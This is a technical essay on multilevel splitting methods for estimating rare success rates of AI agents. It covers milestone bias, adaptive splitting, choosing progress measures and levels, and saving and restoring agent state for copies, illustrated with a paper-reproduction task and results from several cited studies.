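**The evaluator decides when to stop without looking at the successes.** Stopping at the first success at a level and dividing 1 by the number of attempts would overestimate the success rate. If the true rate is 5%, this estimate averages about 16%. López's rule does depend on successes, but it continues at each level until both the successes and the attempts reach set targets. López acknowledges that this leaves a minor bias, which shrinks as the targets grow.

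**The average includes estimates of zero.** With 50 attempts per level, the last stage of the main route produces no successes about 36% of the time. An evaluator who repeats that stage until it produces a success will overestimate the stage's success rate by 57% on average.

In a milestone estimate, the agent continues in its own way with fresh randomness, as splitting requires. However, the estimate breaks the condition on copies, because later stages begin from prepared states that the agent may rarely or never reach. It also omits successes that skip a milestone. An evaluator can fix both problems, and so arrive at fixed-effort splitting, by starting later stages from states the agent reached in its own successful runs of the preceding stage and by counting a completed task as having passed every milestone. Højmark and colleagues made the first change in their experiments wherever the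 agent could pass the preceding milestone.

### The variance when stages are independent

Suppose that all the states in which attempts reach a level are equally promising. With fixed effort, the success rates at the different stages are then independent, apart from the small chance that some stage has no successes. Let pᵢ be the true rate at stage i and p̂ᵢ the measured one. As with plain Monte Carlo, p̂ᵢ has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so the average of its square is

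pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n = pᵢ² × (1 + (1 − pᵢ)/(n pᵢ)).

For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages. The average of the squared estimate is therefore p² times the product of the brackets. Subtracting p² gives the variance, and dividing by p² gives the relative variance, which is the square of the relative error:

relative variance = (1 + (1 − p₁)/(n p₁)) × … × (1 + (1 − pₘ)/(n pₘ)) − 1.

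When every term (1 − pᵢ)/(n pᵢ) is small, the relative variance is close to their sum, which is the approximation that López gives.

In the reproduction task, the main route alone has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With 200 attempts at each stage of that route, the formula's three terms are 0.045, 0.095 and 0.245, so the relative variance is 1.045 × 1.095 × 1.245 − 1, or about 0.42. This gives a relative error of about 65%, the figure given earlier for the milestone estimate. With 600 plain runs from the beginning, the relative error would be about 410%.

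The two designs take about the same total time if every stage takes equally long and a run ends when it fails. The 600 plain runs would include about 60 tries at training the model and 3 at matching the figure, or 663 tries in all, compared with 600 for splitting. The last stage contributes most of the error because it yields only about four successes. Moving attempts there from the earlier stages helps a little. The best division of the 600 attempts, roughly 125, 182 and 293 across the three stages, lowers the relative error to 62%.

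Højmark and colleagues simulated a task with two stages, each with a success rate of 1/20, to check the advantage of splitting. They compared 100 complete runs with 100 runs of each stage and repeated the comparison ten million times. The variance of the estimate was 9.5 times lower with stages, close to the 9.6 given by the formula.

The comparison assumes that both designs use the same amount of compute, because each stage is only part of the task. This favors the staged design if failed runs stop early. About 95 of the 100 complete runs never get past the first stage, so the complete runs involve about 105 stage attempts in total, compared with 200 for the staged design. With equal compute, the staged design's variance would be about five times lower than that of complete runs. The simulation also drew the results of the two stages independently, so it cannot show what happens when some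 states at a level are more likely to lead to success than others.

### Copies with the same ancestor

In a real task, attempts that reach the same level differ in how likely they are to succeed from there. For example, one agent may have installed a software version that will crash during training. Copies inherit the state of the original attempt, so 200 copies made from seven attempts provide much less information than 200 attempts that reached the level separately.

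Højmark and colleagues seem to have met this problem. On one of their ten tasks, only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions looked poor. The next stage started from these states, and the final estimate was so low that even a 99.99% interval did not contain the success rate from complete runs. They blame the poor starting states, which is plausible, though that success rate was based on only one success in 100 runs.

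The size of the effect depends on how much the committor varies among arrivals at a level. Let v be the variance of the committor over the entrance distribution, which is the distribution of states in which unaided attempts first reach the level, divided by the square of its mean. The level then adds roughly

v/(expected number of arrivals)

to the relative variance.

In the whole reproduction task, with both routes, about 98% of arrivals at level 2 have trained the model and have a committor of 0.02. The other 2% have already succeeded, so their committor is 1. This makes v about 12. With 200 attempts per stage there are only about ten arrivals, so the extra term is about 1.2. The formula for independent stages gives a relative error of 53%, but the true figure is about 123%. Splitting is still much more accurate than 600 plain runs, which have a relative error of about 290%.

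More copies at level 2 would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number, the relative error would be 117%, because only more attempts from level 1 can improve the estimate of how often an attempt finds the authors' model.

Since nobody knows v for a real task, the evaluator should estimate the variance from replicates, which are independent repetitions of the whole procedure. Even this can mislead when the estimates are skewed. Ten replicates with 200 attempts per stage have a 14% chance of all missing the second route and giving similar estimates that are too low.

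### Adaptive multilevel splitting

With fixed levels, the evaluator must guess in advance which thresholds the agent will pass reasonably often. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader proposed in 2007, sets the levels from the results of the attempts. The evaluator chooses the number of attempts n and the minimum number k to discard in each round, then proceeds as follows.

1. Run n attempts to the end, whether they succeed or fail. Record the progress after every turn and note the highest progress that each attempt reached.
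2. Set the level at the k-th lowest of these n maxima. If that maximum belongs to a success, or if no attempt has a higher one, go to step 6.
3. Discard every attempt whose maximum is at or below the level. Let K be the number discarded, which may be more than k.
4. Replace each discarded attempt with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy begins at the first turn in which the survivor's progress was above the level, and continues from there to the end with fresh randomness.
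5. Repeat from step 2.
6. Multiply together the fraction (n − K)/n from every round, and multiply the result by the fraction of the final n attempts that succeeded.

If none of the final attempts succeeded, the last fraction is zero, and so is the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased even though the evaluator uses the same attempts to choose the levels and to measure the rates. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* for any n, any k and any progress measure that places all successes above some threshold. A bad progress measure makes the estimates more variable but does not change their average. Earlier proofs had assumed that the progress measure was the committor itself. The 2018 proof covers processes that move in steps and whose next state depends only on the current one, which includes an agent if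 its saved state is complete.

The proof restricts how the evaluator picks a level. Whether the level is at or below some value must depend only on what the attempts did until they first rose above that value. The k-th lowest maximum satisfies this rule. Moving a level after seeing which attempts later succeeded would break it.

Ties need careful handling. Bréhier and colleagues point out that even a finely graded progress measure produces them. A copy may start at its parent's highest point and never rise above it, so both have the same maximum. Ties are normal with milestones, because progress takes only a few values.

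Suppose k = 1 and 180 of 200 attempts at the reproduction task never install the software. All 180 have a maximum of 0, so the evaluator must discard them together, and the factor for that round is 20/200, or 0.1. If the evaluator discarded them one at a time, with a factor of 199/200 for each, the product after 180 rounds would be about 0.41. This first stage alone would make the estimate about four times too high.

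When the evaluator handles ties correctly, the levels fall at the milestones, and the method is almost the same as fixed effort. Adaptive levels are worth using only when the progress measure distinguishes more states than the milestones do. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* uses a different rule, which gives each sample a random number and ranks tied samples by it. But that analysis covers random vectors, not attempts that unfold over time, so an evaluator should not assume the rule works in the steps above.

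### The best case for adaptive splitting

In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) analyse an idealised case in which the variance of adaptive splitting has a simple formula. They assume that there are no ties and that every replacement is an independent draw from all possible attempts that exceed the current level. Copies of existing attempts generally don't meet the second assumption, but they come close when the chance of further progress depends only on the progress so far.

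With k = 1, each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n, so after J rounds it is (1 − 1/n)ᴶ. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, note that the distribution of the estimate involves a Poisson variable with mean −n ln p. This variable is J, the number of rounds. If J is Poisson with mean λ, the average of aᴶ is e^(λ(a − 1)).

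- Putting in a = 1 − 1/n gives e^(ln p), or p, so the estimate is unbiased.
- Putting in a = (1 − 1/n)² gives the average of the squared estimate, which is p² × p^(−1/n).

The relative variance is therefore p^(−1/n) − 1. For p = 1 in a million and n = 100, it is 10^0.06 − 1, or about 0.148, and the relative error is about 38%. The procedure takes 100 complete attempts and, on average, about 1,380 partial ones. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 6.7 million complete attempts for the same relative error.

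For large n, the relative error is close to √(−ln p/n). Making p a thousand times smaller adds only about 6.9 to −ln p, but plain Monte Carlo would need a thousand times as many attempts to keep the same relative error. This is the main advantage of splitting for very rare events, but it depends on the idealised assumptions. If the progress measure ranks a promising attempt below a hopeless one, the evaluator may discard the promising attempt, and the error can be much larger.

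The choice of k mostly affects how long the run takes. In the idealised case, k = 1 gives the lowest variance, but each replacement must finish before the next round can start. If each replacement takes half an hour, 1,380 rounds take about 29 days. With k = 10, there are about a tenth as many rounds, and the ten replacements in each round can run in parallel, so the run takes about three days. The central limit theorem in the 2018 paper shows that k has no effect on the variance when n is large enough.

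Less is known outside the idealised case. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) describes the adaptive method as the limit of a method with fixed levels and a constant number of attempts, as the levels get closer together. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* proves that, for large samples, adaptive levels give the same precision as optimally placed fixed levels. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) proves for a broad class of processes that the estimate converges to the true value and that its errors become normally distributed. None of these results gives the n needed for a particular agent and task.

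### Checking progress once per turn

In physics and chemistry, splitting estimates are often biased because a molecule moves continuously, but a computer usually calculates its position only at separate times. If the molecule crosses a level and returns between two of these times, the simulation misses the crossing. Hodgson and colleagues observe that this bias is hard to quantify, and that most earlier work either accepted it or tried to reduce it with finer time steps. Their method avoids it for some processes by simulating the path in increasing detail until it is certain whether a crossing occurred.

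An agent that acts in turns does not have this problem, because its attempts already consist of separate steps. The environment may change during a turn, for instance while a training job runs in the background, but the evaluator only needs the complete state at the end of the turn. If the agent produces the right figure and deletes it within a single command, a grader that checks only between turns will miss the success. It would miss it in a plain run too, so splitting and plain Monte Carlo still estimate the same probability.

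The estimate is biased if the evaluator checks for success less often during splitting than in ordinary attempts. To save money, they might run the grader only every tenth turn and miss figures that the agent produced and later overwrote. Checking the intermediate levels every tenth turn does not bias the estimate, provided that every success still registers. If an attempt passes level 1 between two checks, the evaluator copies it at the next check, from the state it has reached by then.

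## Choosing a measure of progress and placing the levels

A poor progress measure does not bias the splitting estimate, but it can waste most of the copies on attempts that look advanced but rarely succeed. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* calls the choice of measure the main limit on the efficiency of these methods.

### The ideal measure

The ideal progress measure is the committor, the probability of eventual success from a given state. To see why, suppose that R attempts reach a level and the evaluator makes c copies of each. Let q(x) be the chance of reaching the next level from state x, and let q be the average of q(x) over the arrivals. Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese (2002), in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, give the variance of the measured success rate at the next stage as

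(q(1 − q) + (c − 1) × variance of q(x))/(Rc).

The first term would remain even if every state at the level had the same chance of reaching the next one. The second comes from differences in that chance and is zero when there are none. It is the only part that the progress measure can remove. Garvels and colleagues extend the argument to any number of levels and conclude that all states at a level should have the same chance of eventual success. The levels should therefore be thresholds of the committor, or of any measure that ranks states in the same order.

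On the reproduction task, the committor is 0.0002 at the start, 0.002 once the agent has installed the software and 0.02 once it has trained the model. The milestones put these states in the same order, but they may still miss progress on the second route. Suppose 5% of the agents that install the software go to the original authors' website instead of training a model, and 2% of these find a trained model there. After installing the software, an agent's chance of success by this route is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, as before. An attempt that has reached the website has a committor of 0.02, the same as one that has trained the model, but it stays at level 1 under the milestones. If the evaluator puts both states at level 2, about 10% of attempts get there from level 1, and all of them have the same chance of success. With 200 attempts per stage, the relative error falls from 123% to 60%.

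Nobody knows the committor for a real task. Its value at the starting state is p, so finding it for every state is at least as hard as the original problem, as Garvels and colleagues point out. Bréhier and colleagues treat a known committor as an idealised case, useful only for working out the best performance adaptive splitting could achieve. An evaluator therefore has to look for a measure that ranks states in roughly the same order as the committor.

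### What a poor measure costs

The cost of a poor measure has a simple formula when progress is continuous, so that no attempt can jump over a level. Let u be the probability of reaching a given level, and let v(u) be the variance of the committor among arrivals there, divided by the square of its mean. For adaptive splitting with a large number of attempts n, the limiting variance that Cérou and colleagues derive is equivalent to

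relative variance ≈ (1/n) × ∫ (1 + 2v(u))/u du, with u running from p to 1.

If the measure is the committor, v is zero everywhere and the integral is ln(1/p), as in the idealised case. For p = 2 in 10,000, this gives a relative variance of 8.5/n, compared with about 5,000/n for plain Monte Carlo.

The same formula gives the worst case. The committor varies most when every arrival is certain either to succeed or to fail. Its mean at the level is p/u, so v(u) can be at most u/p − 1. The relative variance is then just under 2(1 − p)/(np), or about 10,000/n for the same p. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) cites the general bound that, for large n, the variance is at most twice that of plain Monte Carlo, whatever the measure. A bad enough measure can therefore make splitting worse than running the agent n times.

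A measure of progress works badly when attempts usually reach a level in a different way from the attempts that go on to succeed. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, prove that if a state is rare among arrivals at a level but common among the attempts that later succeed, splitting loses efficiency as success becomes rarer. They also prove that in this case the estimate will very probably be too low, even over a large number of repetitions, which they call apparent bias. The estimator is still unbiased because a few repetitions give values that are far too high, but an evaluator will probably never see one.

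For example, suppose that 99% of the agents that install the software use a ready-made package, which nearly always crashes during training, and 1% compile the software from source. Suppose also that the committor is 0.18 for compiled software and about 0.0002 for the package, so that the average is still 0.002. If an evaluator starts 200 attempts and treats all installations alike, there is an 82% chance that no attempt produces a compiled installation. In that case, the estimate averages about 2 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 18% of cases, it averages about 1 in 1,000, which is five times too high.

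Glasserman and colleagues tested splitting on customers who pass through two queues in a row, where they could calculate the true probabilities. In one case, the rare event usually happened because the first queue grew long and then emptied into the second, but the levels were suited to both queues growing together. After about 12 billion simulated steps, the estimate was up to five orders of magnitude too low. The results were much better when the queues usually grew together, though a 99% confidence interval was still far from the true value. Even levels that follow the most likely path do not guarantee an efficient estimate.

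A natural measure of progress, such as closeness to the goal, can also be the worse one. Bréhier and colleagues, who proved that adaptive splitting is unbiased, tried three measures on a particle that can travel between two low points in a landscape by either of two channels. They repeated the procedure six million times for each measure, with 100 attempts per repetition. In the rarest case they tabulate, with a probability of around 1 in 10 billion, leaving out the 1,000 highest estimates lowered the average by 23% when the measure was distance from the start and by 93% when it was closeness to the goal. An evaluator who used closeness to the goal and could run only a few hundred repetitions would probably have got an estimate more than ten times too low.

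Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, also found that poor measures could slow convergence and make the variance peak, and that both problems disappeared when they used the committor as the measure.

Garvels and colleagues tested how much computing time a good measure of progress can save. Their rare event was an overflow of the second of two queues, and the obvious measure was the number of customers in that queue. Most overflows begin with the first queue filling up, but this measure shows no progress while that happens. The same problem would arise with an agent that spends half its attempt writing tools before it starts on the task. In all nine settings they compared, the obvious measure needed at least 30 times as much computing time as one based on the committor to reach the same accuracy. But they could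 estimate the committor by simulating the queues backwards in time from an overflow, which is not possible with an agent.

When a task has several distinct ways to succeed, one measure may not suit them all. *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets* (Wadman, Crommelin and Frank, 2014) proposes estimating the probability of each way separately. For the reproduction task, the evaluator could do one splitting run that counts only successes with a model the agent trained, and another that counts only those with the authors' model. Each run would have its own progress measure, and the sum of the two estimates would estimate p.

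### Milestones that success does not need

Whereas a poor measure only adds variance to splitting, a badly chosen milestone can make the average of a milestone estimate wrong. If the later stages start from representative states, the milestone estimate converges to

p × (share of successes that pass every milestone in order).

This share is one half on the reproduction task. With 20,000 runs at each stage, a 95% interval would span roughly 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000, well below the true value of 2 in 10,000.

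The share can be much smaller if the milestones have no natural order. Suppose a program has four bugs, the agent must fix them all, and it is equally likely to fix them in any of the 24 possible orders. An evaluator who requires one order will get estimates that average 1/24 of the true success rate. The milestone runs do not reveal this error because they do not measure how many successes take another path.

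### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues measured this bias on ten tasks that an agent could complete fairly often. The tasks involved running commands, writing Python code and solving logic and arithmetic problems, and some came from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The researchers chose tasks in which each step uses the result of the previous one, which favours the milestone method. GPT-4o did six of the tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo did the other four.

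For each task they did 100 complete runs, plus 100 runs for each milestone. All runs used a temperature of 1, no cutoff on unlikely tokens, and a limit of 30 messages per attempt. Both kinds of run used the same prompt, which told the agent to submit an answer at each milestone. For milestones after the first, each run continued from a randomly chosen attempt that had passed the previous milestone, with the number of messages that attempt had left.

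They graded the same complete runs in two ways. The stricter rule required a correct answer at every milestone, in the right order, while the other required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Success rate, every milestone required | Success rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of its 97.5% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent script | 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
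| debugging program | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.364 | 0.452 |
| marathon pace | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.176 | 0.232 |
| collatz sequence | 3 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.666 | 0.753 |
| secret santa | 3 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.317 | 0.398 |
| scavenger hunt | 5 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.392 | 0.477 |
| food sales | 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.769 | 0.844 |
| fibonacci square | 3 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.248 | 0.328 |
| freon volume | 2 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.556 | 0.649 |
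| double then double | 8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.952 | 0.966 |

Under the stricter rule, the milestone estimates were close to the success rates. Only the interval for "agent script", the task with the poor starting states described earlier, did not contain the success rate. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten intervals were too low to contain the success rate.

Some of these misses could be due to chance. The success rates come from 100 runs each, so they have standard errors of up to five percentage points. For "collatz sequence" and "marathon pace", the rate was less than two points above the upper limit. But chance is a poor explanation for "food sales", "freon volume" and "scavenger hunt", where the estimates were 18, 35 and 40 points too low.

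Since both rules grade the same runs, dividing the stricter rule's success rate by the other rule's gives the share of successes that passed every milestone in order. It was 64% for "freon volume" and 58% for "scavenger hunt". These shares account for most of the shortfall on both tasks. Another, smaller error may also contribute, because the milestone estimate was below the success rate on eight of the ten tasks even under the stricter rule. Most of these gaps are small enough to be noise.

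All ten tasks are much easier than the ones evaluators need these methods for. The share of successes that pass every milestone could be higher or lower when p is 1 in 10,000. There is some reason to expect it to be lower, since an agent that can hardly ever complete the intended route may succeed mostly through shortcuts. The same study also tested estimates that discount an expert's help, and they were even less accurate.

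Højmark and colleagues attribute the underestimates to successes that do not follow the prescribed sequence. They give several ways in which this happens:

- The agent can complete the milestones in a different order, as when it fixes several bugs in a large program.
- A milestone depends only weakly on the one before. In one of their tasks, a step had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier steps could still guess correctly 1 time in 12.
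- The agent finds an unexpected approach. One problem assumed a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour.
- The agent reaches the milestone without the grader noticing, for example because it forgets to submit the answer or uses the wrong syntax.

They still expect the milestone method to work on a narrow range of tasks with only one sensible sequence of steps. Their example is setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address. They think such tasks will become less typical as evaluations grow more complex.

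### Counting later progress as earlier progress

Researchers can handle an unnecessary milestone by counting a level as reached if the agent reaches it or any later level. Every attempt that reaches level 3 then also counts as reaching level 2, so p is exactly the product of the chances of getting from each level to the next.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to score agents in Minecraft. Its main task has 22 milestones on the way to opening a portal, including wood, iron, diamond and obsidian. The score is the value of the highest milestone the scorer has confirmed so far, and a run counts as reaching a milestone if its final score is at least that milestone's value. A run with confirmed obsidian therefore counts as having reached the diamond, even if the scorer has no record of one. The paper reports how far agents get, but does not multiply the rates to estimate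 a rare success.

The counting rule alone barely improves a milestone estimate that uses prepared starts. On the reproduction task, it raises the M1-to-M2 success rate from 0.05 to 0.051, because attempts that find the authors' model now count as passing M2. If the evaluator then starts every run of the last stage from a prepared M2 state, the success rate there is still 0.02. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.051 × 0.02, or 1.02 in 10,000, which is about half of the true value.

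The evaluator must also carry the finished attempts forward as successes. About 2% of the attempts that reach level 2 have already completed the task, so the correct success rate for the last stage is

(0.05 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 1)/0.051 = 0.0392.

The product is then 0.1 × 0.051 × 0.0392, or 2 in 10,000. Splitting does this automatically, since a copy of a finished attempt is also finished. An evaluator who has to use prepared starts can instead add the probabilities of the routes: 0.1 × (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.001). In either case, the runs from M1 must be able to continue to success, and the evaluator needs far more than 200 of them to detect the second route reliably.

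### Candidate measures for an agent

The simplest progress measure is the number of milestones the agent has completed, in any order. It takes little compute, is easy to check, and avoids the problem with the four bugs. But it gives all milestones equal weight, and a promising attempt gets the same score as a hopeless one that has completed the same number.

Passing more milestones need not mean a higher chance of completing the task, as *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows. Each of its Minecraft tasks has a graph of which milestones must come before others, so the agent need not follow a single sequence. On tasks with several steps, GPT-5.4 completed more of the milestones than GPT-5.2 (43.4% versus 40.9%) but finished fewer of the tasks (7.6% versus 9.8%). This comparison is between models, whereas splitting compares attempts by the same agent.

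A judge model can provide a finer measure by reading the attempt so far and scoring its progress, say from 0 to 100. It could give credit for steps that are not on the list of milestones, such as reaching the authors' website. If a separate grader decides which attempts have succeeded, the judge's errors affect only the variance of the estimate. Noisy scores favour long attempts, because an attempt with a hundred turns has a hundred chances to get a score that is too high by accident. If the judge might score the same state differently twice, the evaluator should save the score with the state and reuse it for the copies.

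Another option is to learn the committor from data. In machine learning, a function that predicts eventual success from the current state is called a value function. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) estimates the committor of a physical system from recorded data and uses it as the progress measure in adaptive splitting. The learned measure needed little prior knowledge of the system and could give more precise estimates than hand-chosen measures.

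The difficulty is getting enough examples of success. *Active Importance Sampling for Variational Objectives Dominated by Rare Events* (2020) trained a small neural network to predict the committor of a particle in a standard test landscape. The predictions agreed well with simulation when the training data deliberately included rare transitions, but they were poor when the same amount of data came from one ordinary simulation. An agent that fails 600 complete runs is an extreme case of this problem, because a model trained on those runs would learn to predict failure everywhere.

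An evaluator could instead train the model on runs that start from later levels. On the reproduction task, 1,000 runs from M2 would give about 20 successes. The evaluator could also train it to predict whether an attempt will reach the next level, which happens more often than success. Either way, the evaluator should use separate runs for training and for the estimate, so that the measure cannot depend on which of the estimate's attempts later succeed.

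Such a model could also take the agent's internal activations as input. These may contain information that the agent has not put into words, but they leave out anything in the environment that the agent has not seen, such as a training job that crashed a minute ago.

### How far apart to place the levels

With too few levels, each stage is nearly as hard as the whole task, while with too many, the evaluator uses most of the runs to measure steps that almost always succeed. Garvels and colleagues report a rule from earlier work that places the levels so that the chance of getting from each to the next is about e⁻², or 0.135, and makes about e², or seven, copies of each attempt that reaches the next level. For a task with success rate p, this gives about ½ ln(1/p) stages. If p is 2 in 10,000, the formula gives 4.3, so the evaluator would use four.

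A short calculation for fixed effort shows how much the exact spacing matters. Suppose that every stage has the same success rate q, so that the number of stages is ln(1/p)/ln(1/q). If the evaluator divides N attempts equally between the stages, the approximate formula for independent stages gives

relative variance ≈ (ln(1/p))²/N × (1/q − 1)/(ln(1/q))².

Only the last factor depends on q. It is smallest when q is about 0.2, slightly higher than the e⁻² rule suggests, but the exact value hardly matters:

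| Success rate at each stage | Relative variance, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.135 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 1.37 |
| 0.01 | 3.02 |

Any success rate per stage from about 0.05 to 0.5 therefore works reasonably well. For p = 2 in 10,000, an estimate from four stages with equal success rates and 150 attempts each would have a relative error of about 46%.

These figures assume that all states at a level are equally promising, that an attempt takes the same time at every stage, that the evaluator can put a level anywhere, and that saving and restoring states takes no time. An agent will rarely meet all of these conditions. If restoring a state takes as long as running a stage, fewer levels are better. If later stages take longer, the evaluator should run fewer attempts there than the formula suggests. If states at a level differ greatly in their chances of success,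 a better progress measure will help more than moving the levels.

Pilot runs can find suitable levels:

1. Run about 50 attempts from the start and record their progress after every turn.
2. Put the first level at a value that between a tenth and a third of the attempts exceed.
3. Copy the attempts that exceeded it, let the copies continue, and choose the next level in the same way. Repeat until some attempts succeed or none gets any further.
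4. Fix the levels and the number of attempts at each stage. Then start again with fresh attempts and use only these for the estimate.

The pilot estimates the success rates only roughly, because 50 attempts with a true rate of 0.1 can easily produce two or nine successes. Garvels and colleagues report that fixed effort is much less sensitive than fixed splitting to the choice of levels and copies, though it uses more memory and makes the variance harder to estimate.

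### When one step is nearly all of the difficulty

A pilot may show that the agent passes most levels easily and then gets stuck. Suppose the agent installs the software half the time, trains the model half the time, and matches the figure only 8 times in 10,000. The success probability is again 2 in 10,000. With 200 attempts at each stage, the last stage produces 0.16 successes on average. The relative error is about 250%, not much better than the 290% for 600 complete runs. Moving almost all the attempts to the last stage lowers the error to about 160%.

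Adding levels within the hard step might help, but adding more before it would not. For the last stage, the evaluator could measure how closely the agent's figure agrees with the published one. If three new levels divided the step into four equally likely parts, each part would have a success rate of about 0.17. With 100 attempts at each of the six stages, the relative error would be about 49%, provided that all attempts reaching a given level were equally likely to go on to succeed.

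Some steps have no intermediate states. A wrong password guess brings an agent no closer to success, even if half the letters are correct. Splitting can bring more attempts to such a step, but passing it still takes plain Monte Carlo. Glasserman and colleagues show that when the chance of passing each step shrinks and the number of levels stays fixed, the work needed for a given relative error keeps growing, even under the best conditions.

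In that case the evaluator should make most of the attempts at the hard step. If they all fail, they give an upper bound on that step's success rate. If the step is hard because the model rarely writes a particular sequence of words, importance sampling may work better, since it can make that sequence more common.

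## Saving and restarting an agent partway through a task

Splitting only works if a copy of an attempt has the same chance of success as the original. This is easy to ensure for a simulated queue, whose whole state is a few numbers in memory. An agent's state is spread over a conversation, a machine and often other people's computers, and most tools for saving agents keep only part of it.

### The Markov requirement

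A process is Markov if its future depends on its past only through its present state. For a saved state s, this means that

P(success | s and everything that happened before) = P(success | s),

and the same must hold for the chance of reaching each later level. If s leaves out something that affects how the attempt continues, the proof that splitting is unbiased no longer applies.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) gives two conditions for splitting a simulation. The simulator must be able to pause and resume from its current state, and each continuation must be able to use fresh randomness. López and Azarbahram observe that nearly all simulators of communication networks meet both conditions. Agents often do not meet the first because the evaluator cannot access some of their state.

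*Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a sufficient state for a language-model agent as one that captures everything relevant to future interactions. It includes the state of the environment, the history the model can see, and how much of the attempt remains. An evaluator can leave out anything that no longer matters, like a temporary file that no program will read again. But a fact can matter even if the agent doesn't know it, such as whether its account has permission to rent computers.

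### What the state of an agent contains

| Part of the state | Can an evaluator copy it? | Example from the reproduction task |
|---|---|---|
| Context, including earlier reasoning that the model will read again | Yes, if the evaluator has all of it | A note that one software version crashes |
| The scaffold's memory and counters | Yes, if the scaffold can export them | The number of retries left |
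| Remaining budget | Yes, but the evaluator must record it | Ten minutes of the hour |
| Files and installed packages | Yes | The trained model |
| Running processes | Only by saving the machine's memory too | A training job that is half finished |
| Clocks | The machine's own clock, but not those of other machines | A login that expires at noon |
| Remote services | Rarely, though the evaluator can undo some changes | A rented server |
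| Other people | No | An author who has promised to send the code |

The model is easy to restore because its weights don't change during an attempt and a program can recompute its internal state from the text the model has read. The budget is easier to get wrong. If the scaffold stores the deadline as a clock time, a copy restored after that time will stop immediately.

Software made for other purposes may change a copy deliberately. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with limited permissions, charges a copy's saved budget to the process that now owns it. It also removes permissions that have expired or allow only a limited number of uses. Removing them is a sensible precaution in ordinary use, but in splitting, a copy that lost a single-use permission the original still held might be unable to finish the task, and the estimate would be too low.

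Remote services are harder to save and restore because the evaluator doesn't control them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles some of them with compensating actions, which are operations that reverse earlier ones. When an agent changes a remote database, the software keeps the old values and can later write them back. This would let an evaluator run copies one after another from the same starting point if the service supports the reversal. It wouldn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

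Guo and colleagues also warn that if a program saves the local and remote parts at different times, the combination may describe an environment that never existed. For example, the agent's notes might list a server that it had not yet rented when the program saved the other part.

After restoring a state, Planarian gives the agent a description of what earlier continuations from that state tried and how they ended. This helps the agent recover from mistakes, but splitting would require turning this feature off, because it gives a copy information that the original attempt did not have.

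The evaluator can also replace a remote service with a simulation that can be copied. López and Azarbahram do this for a wireless network, using a generative model that can continue from any intermediate state. This approach estimates the success probability with the simulated service, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that the real service behaves the same way.

### Comparing kinds of snapshot

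In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents, and grouped them by what they restore. The table adds the disk-only snapshots that *SPROUT* uses. A container is an isolated group of programs with its own view of the files, and a virtual machine imitates a whole computer.

| Kind of snapshot | What it saves | What it leaves out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
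| Conversation or workflow | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files, packages and running processes | LangGraph, CrewAI |
| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with the conversation | Running processes, and usually files and packages elsewhere on the machine | Hermes, Cline |
| Whole disk of a container or virtual machine | All files and installed packages | Running processes, and any context stored elsewhere | SPROUT, which saves the context as well |
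| Disk and memory | Files, packages and running processes | Scaffold state stored elsewhere, and remote services | E2B |

A snapshot of only the conversation is enough for a question-answering task, but not for the reproduction task. A copy might read in its context that it had installed the software and then find that the software isn't on the machine.

Workspace snapshots can fail in less obvious ways. By default, Hermes, a general-purpose agent, leaves out files larger than 10 MB. If the trained model in the reproduction task were larger than that, a copy restored at M2 would be missing the file that defines the milestone. Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files, the conversation or both, but for splitting, the evaluator must restore both to the same moment.

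Files and processes also depend on each other. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that rolling back only the processes leaves them working on files that have since changed. Resetting only the files with Git, a version-control program, loses the running processes.

Saving memory along with the disk avoids this inconsistency. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud machines, briefly pauses a machine to save its files and memory, and can start several new machines from one snapshot. If the scaffold runs outside that machine, the evaluator also has to save the agent's conversation.

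The main objection to saving memory is that it takes a lot of storage. In the experiments with SPROUT, each machine had 8 GB of memory, and one model averaged about 150 tool calls per attempt. Saving all the memory after every call would take up to 1.2 terabytes for an attempt of that length.

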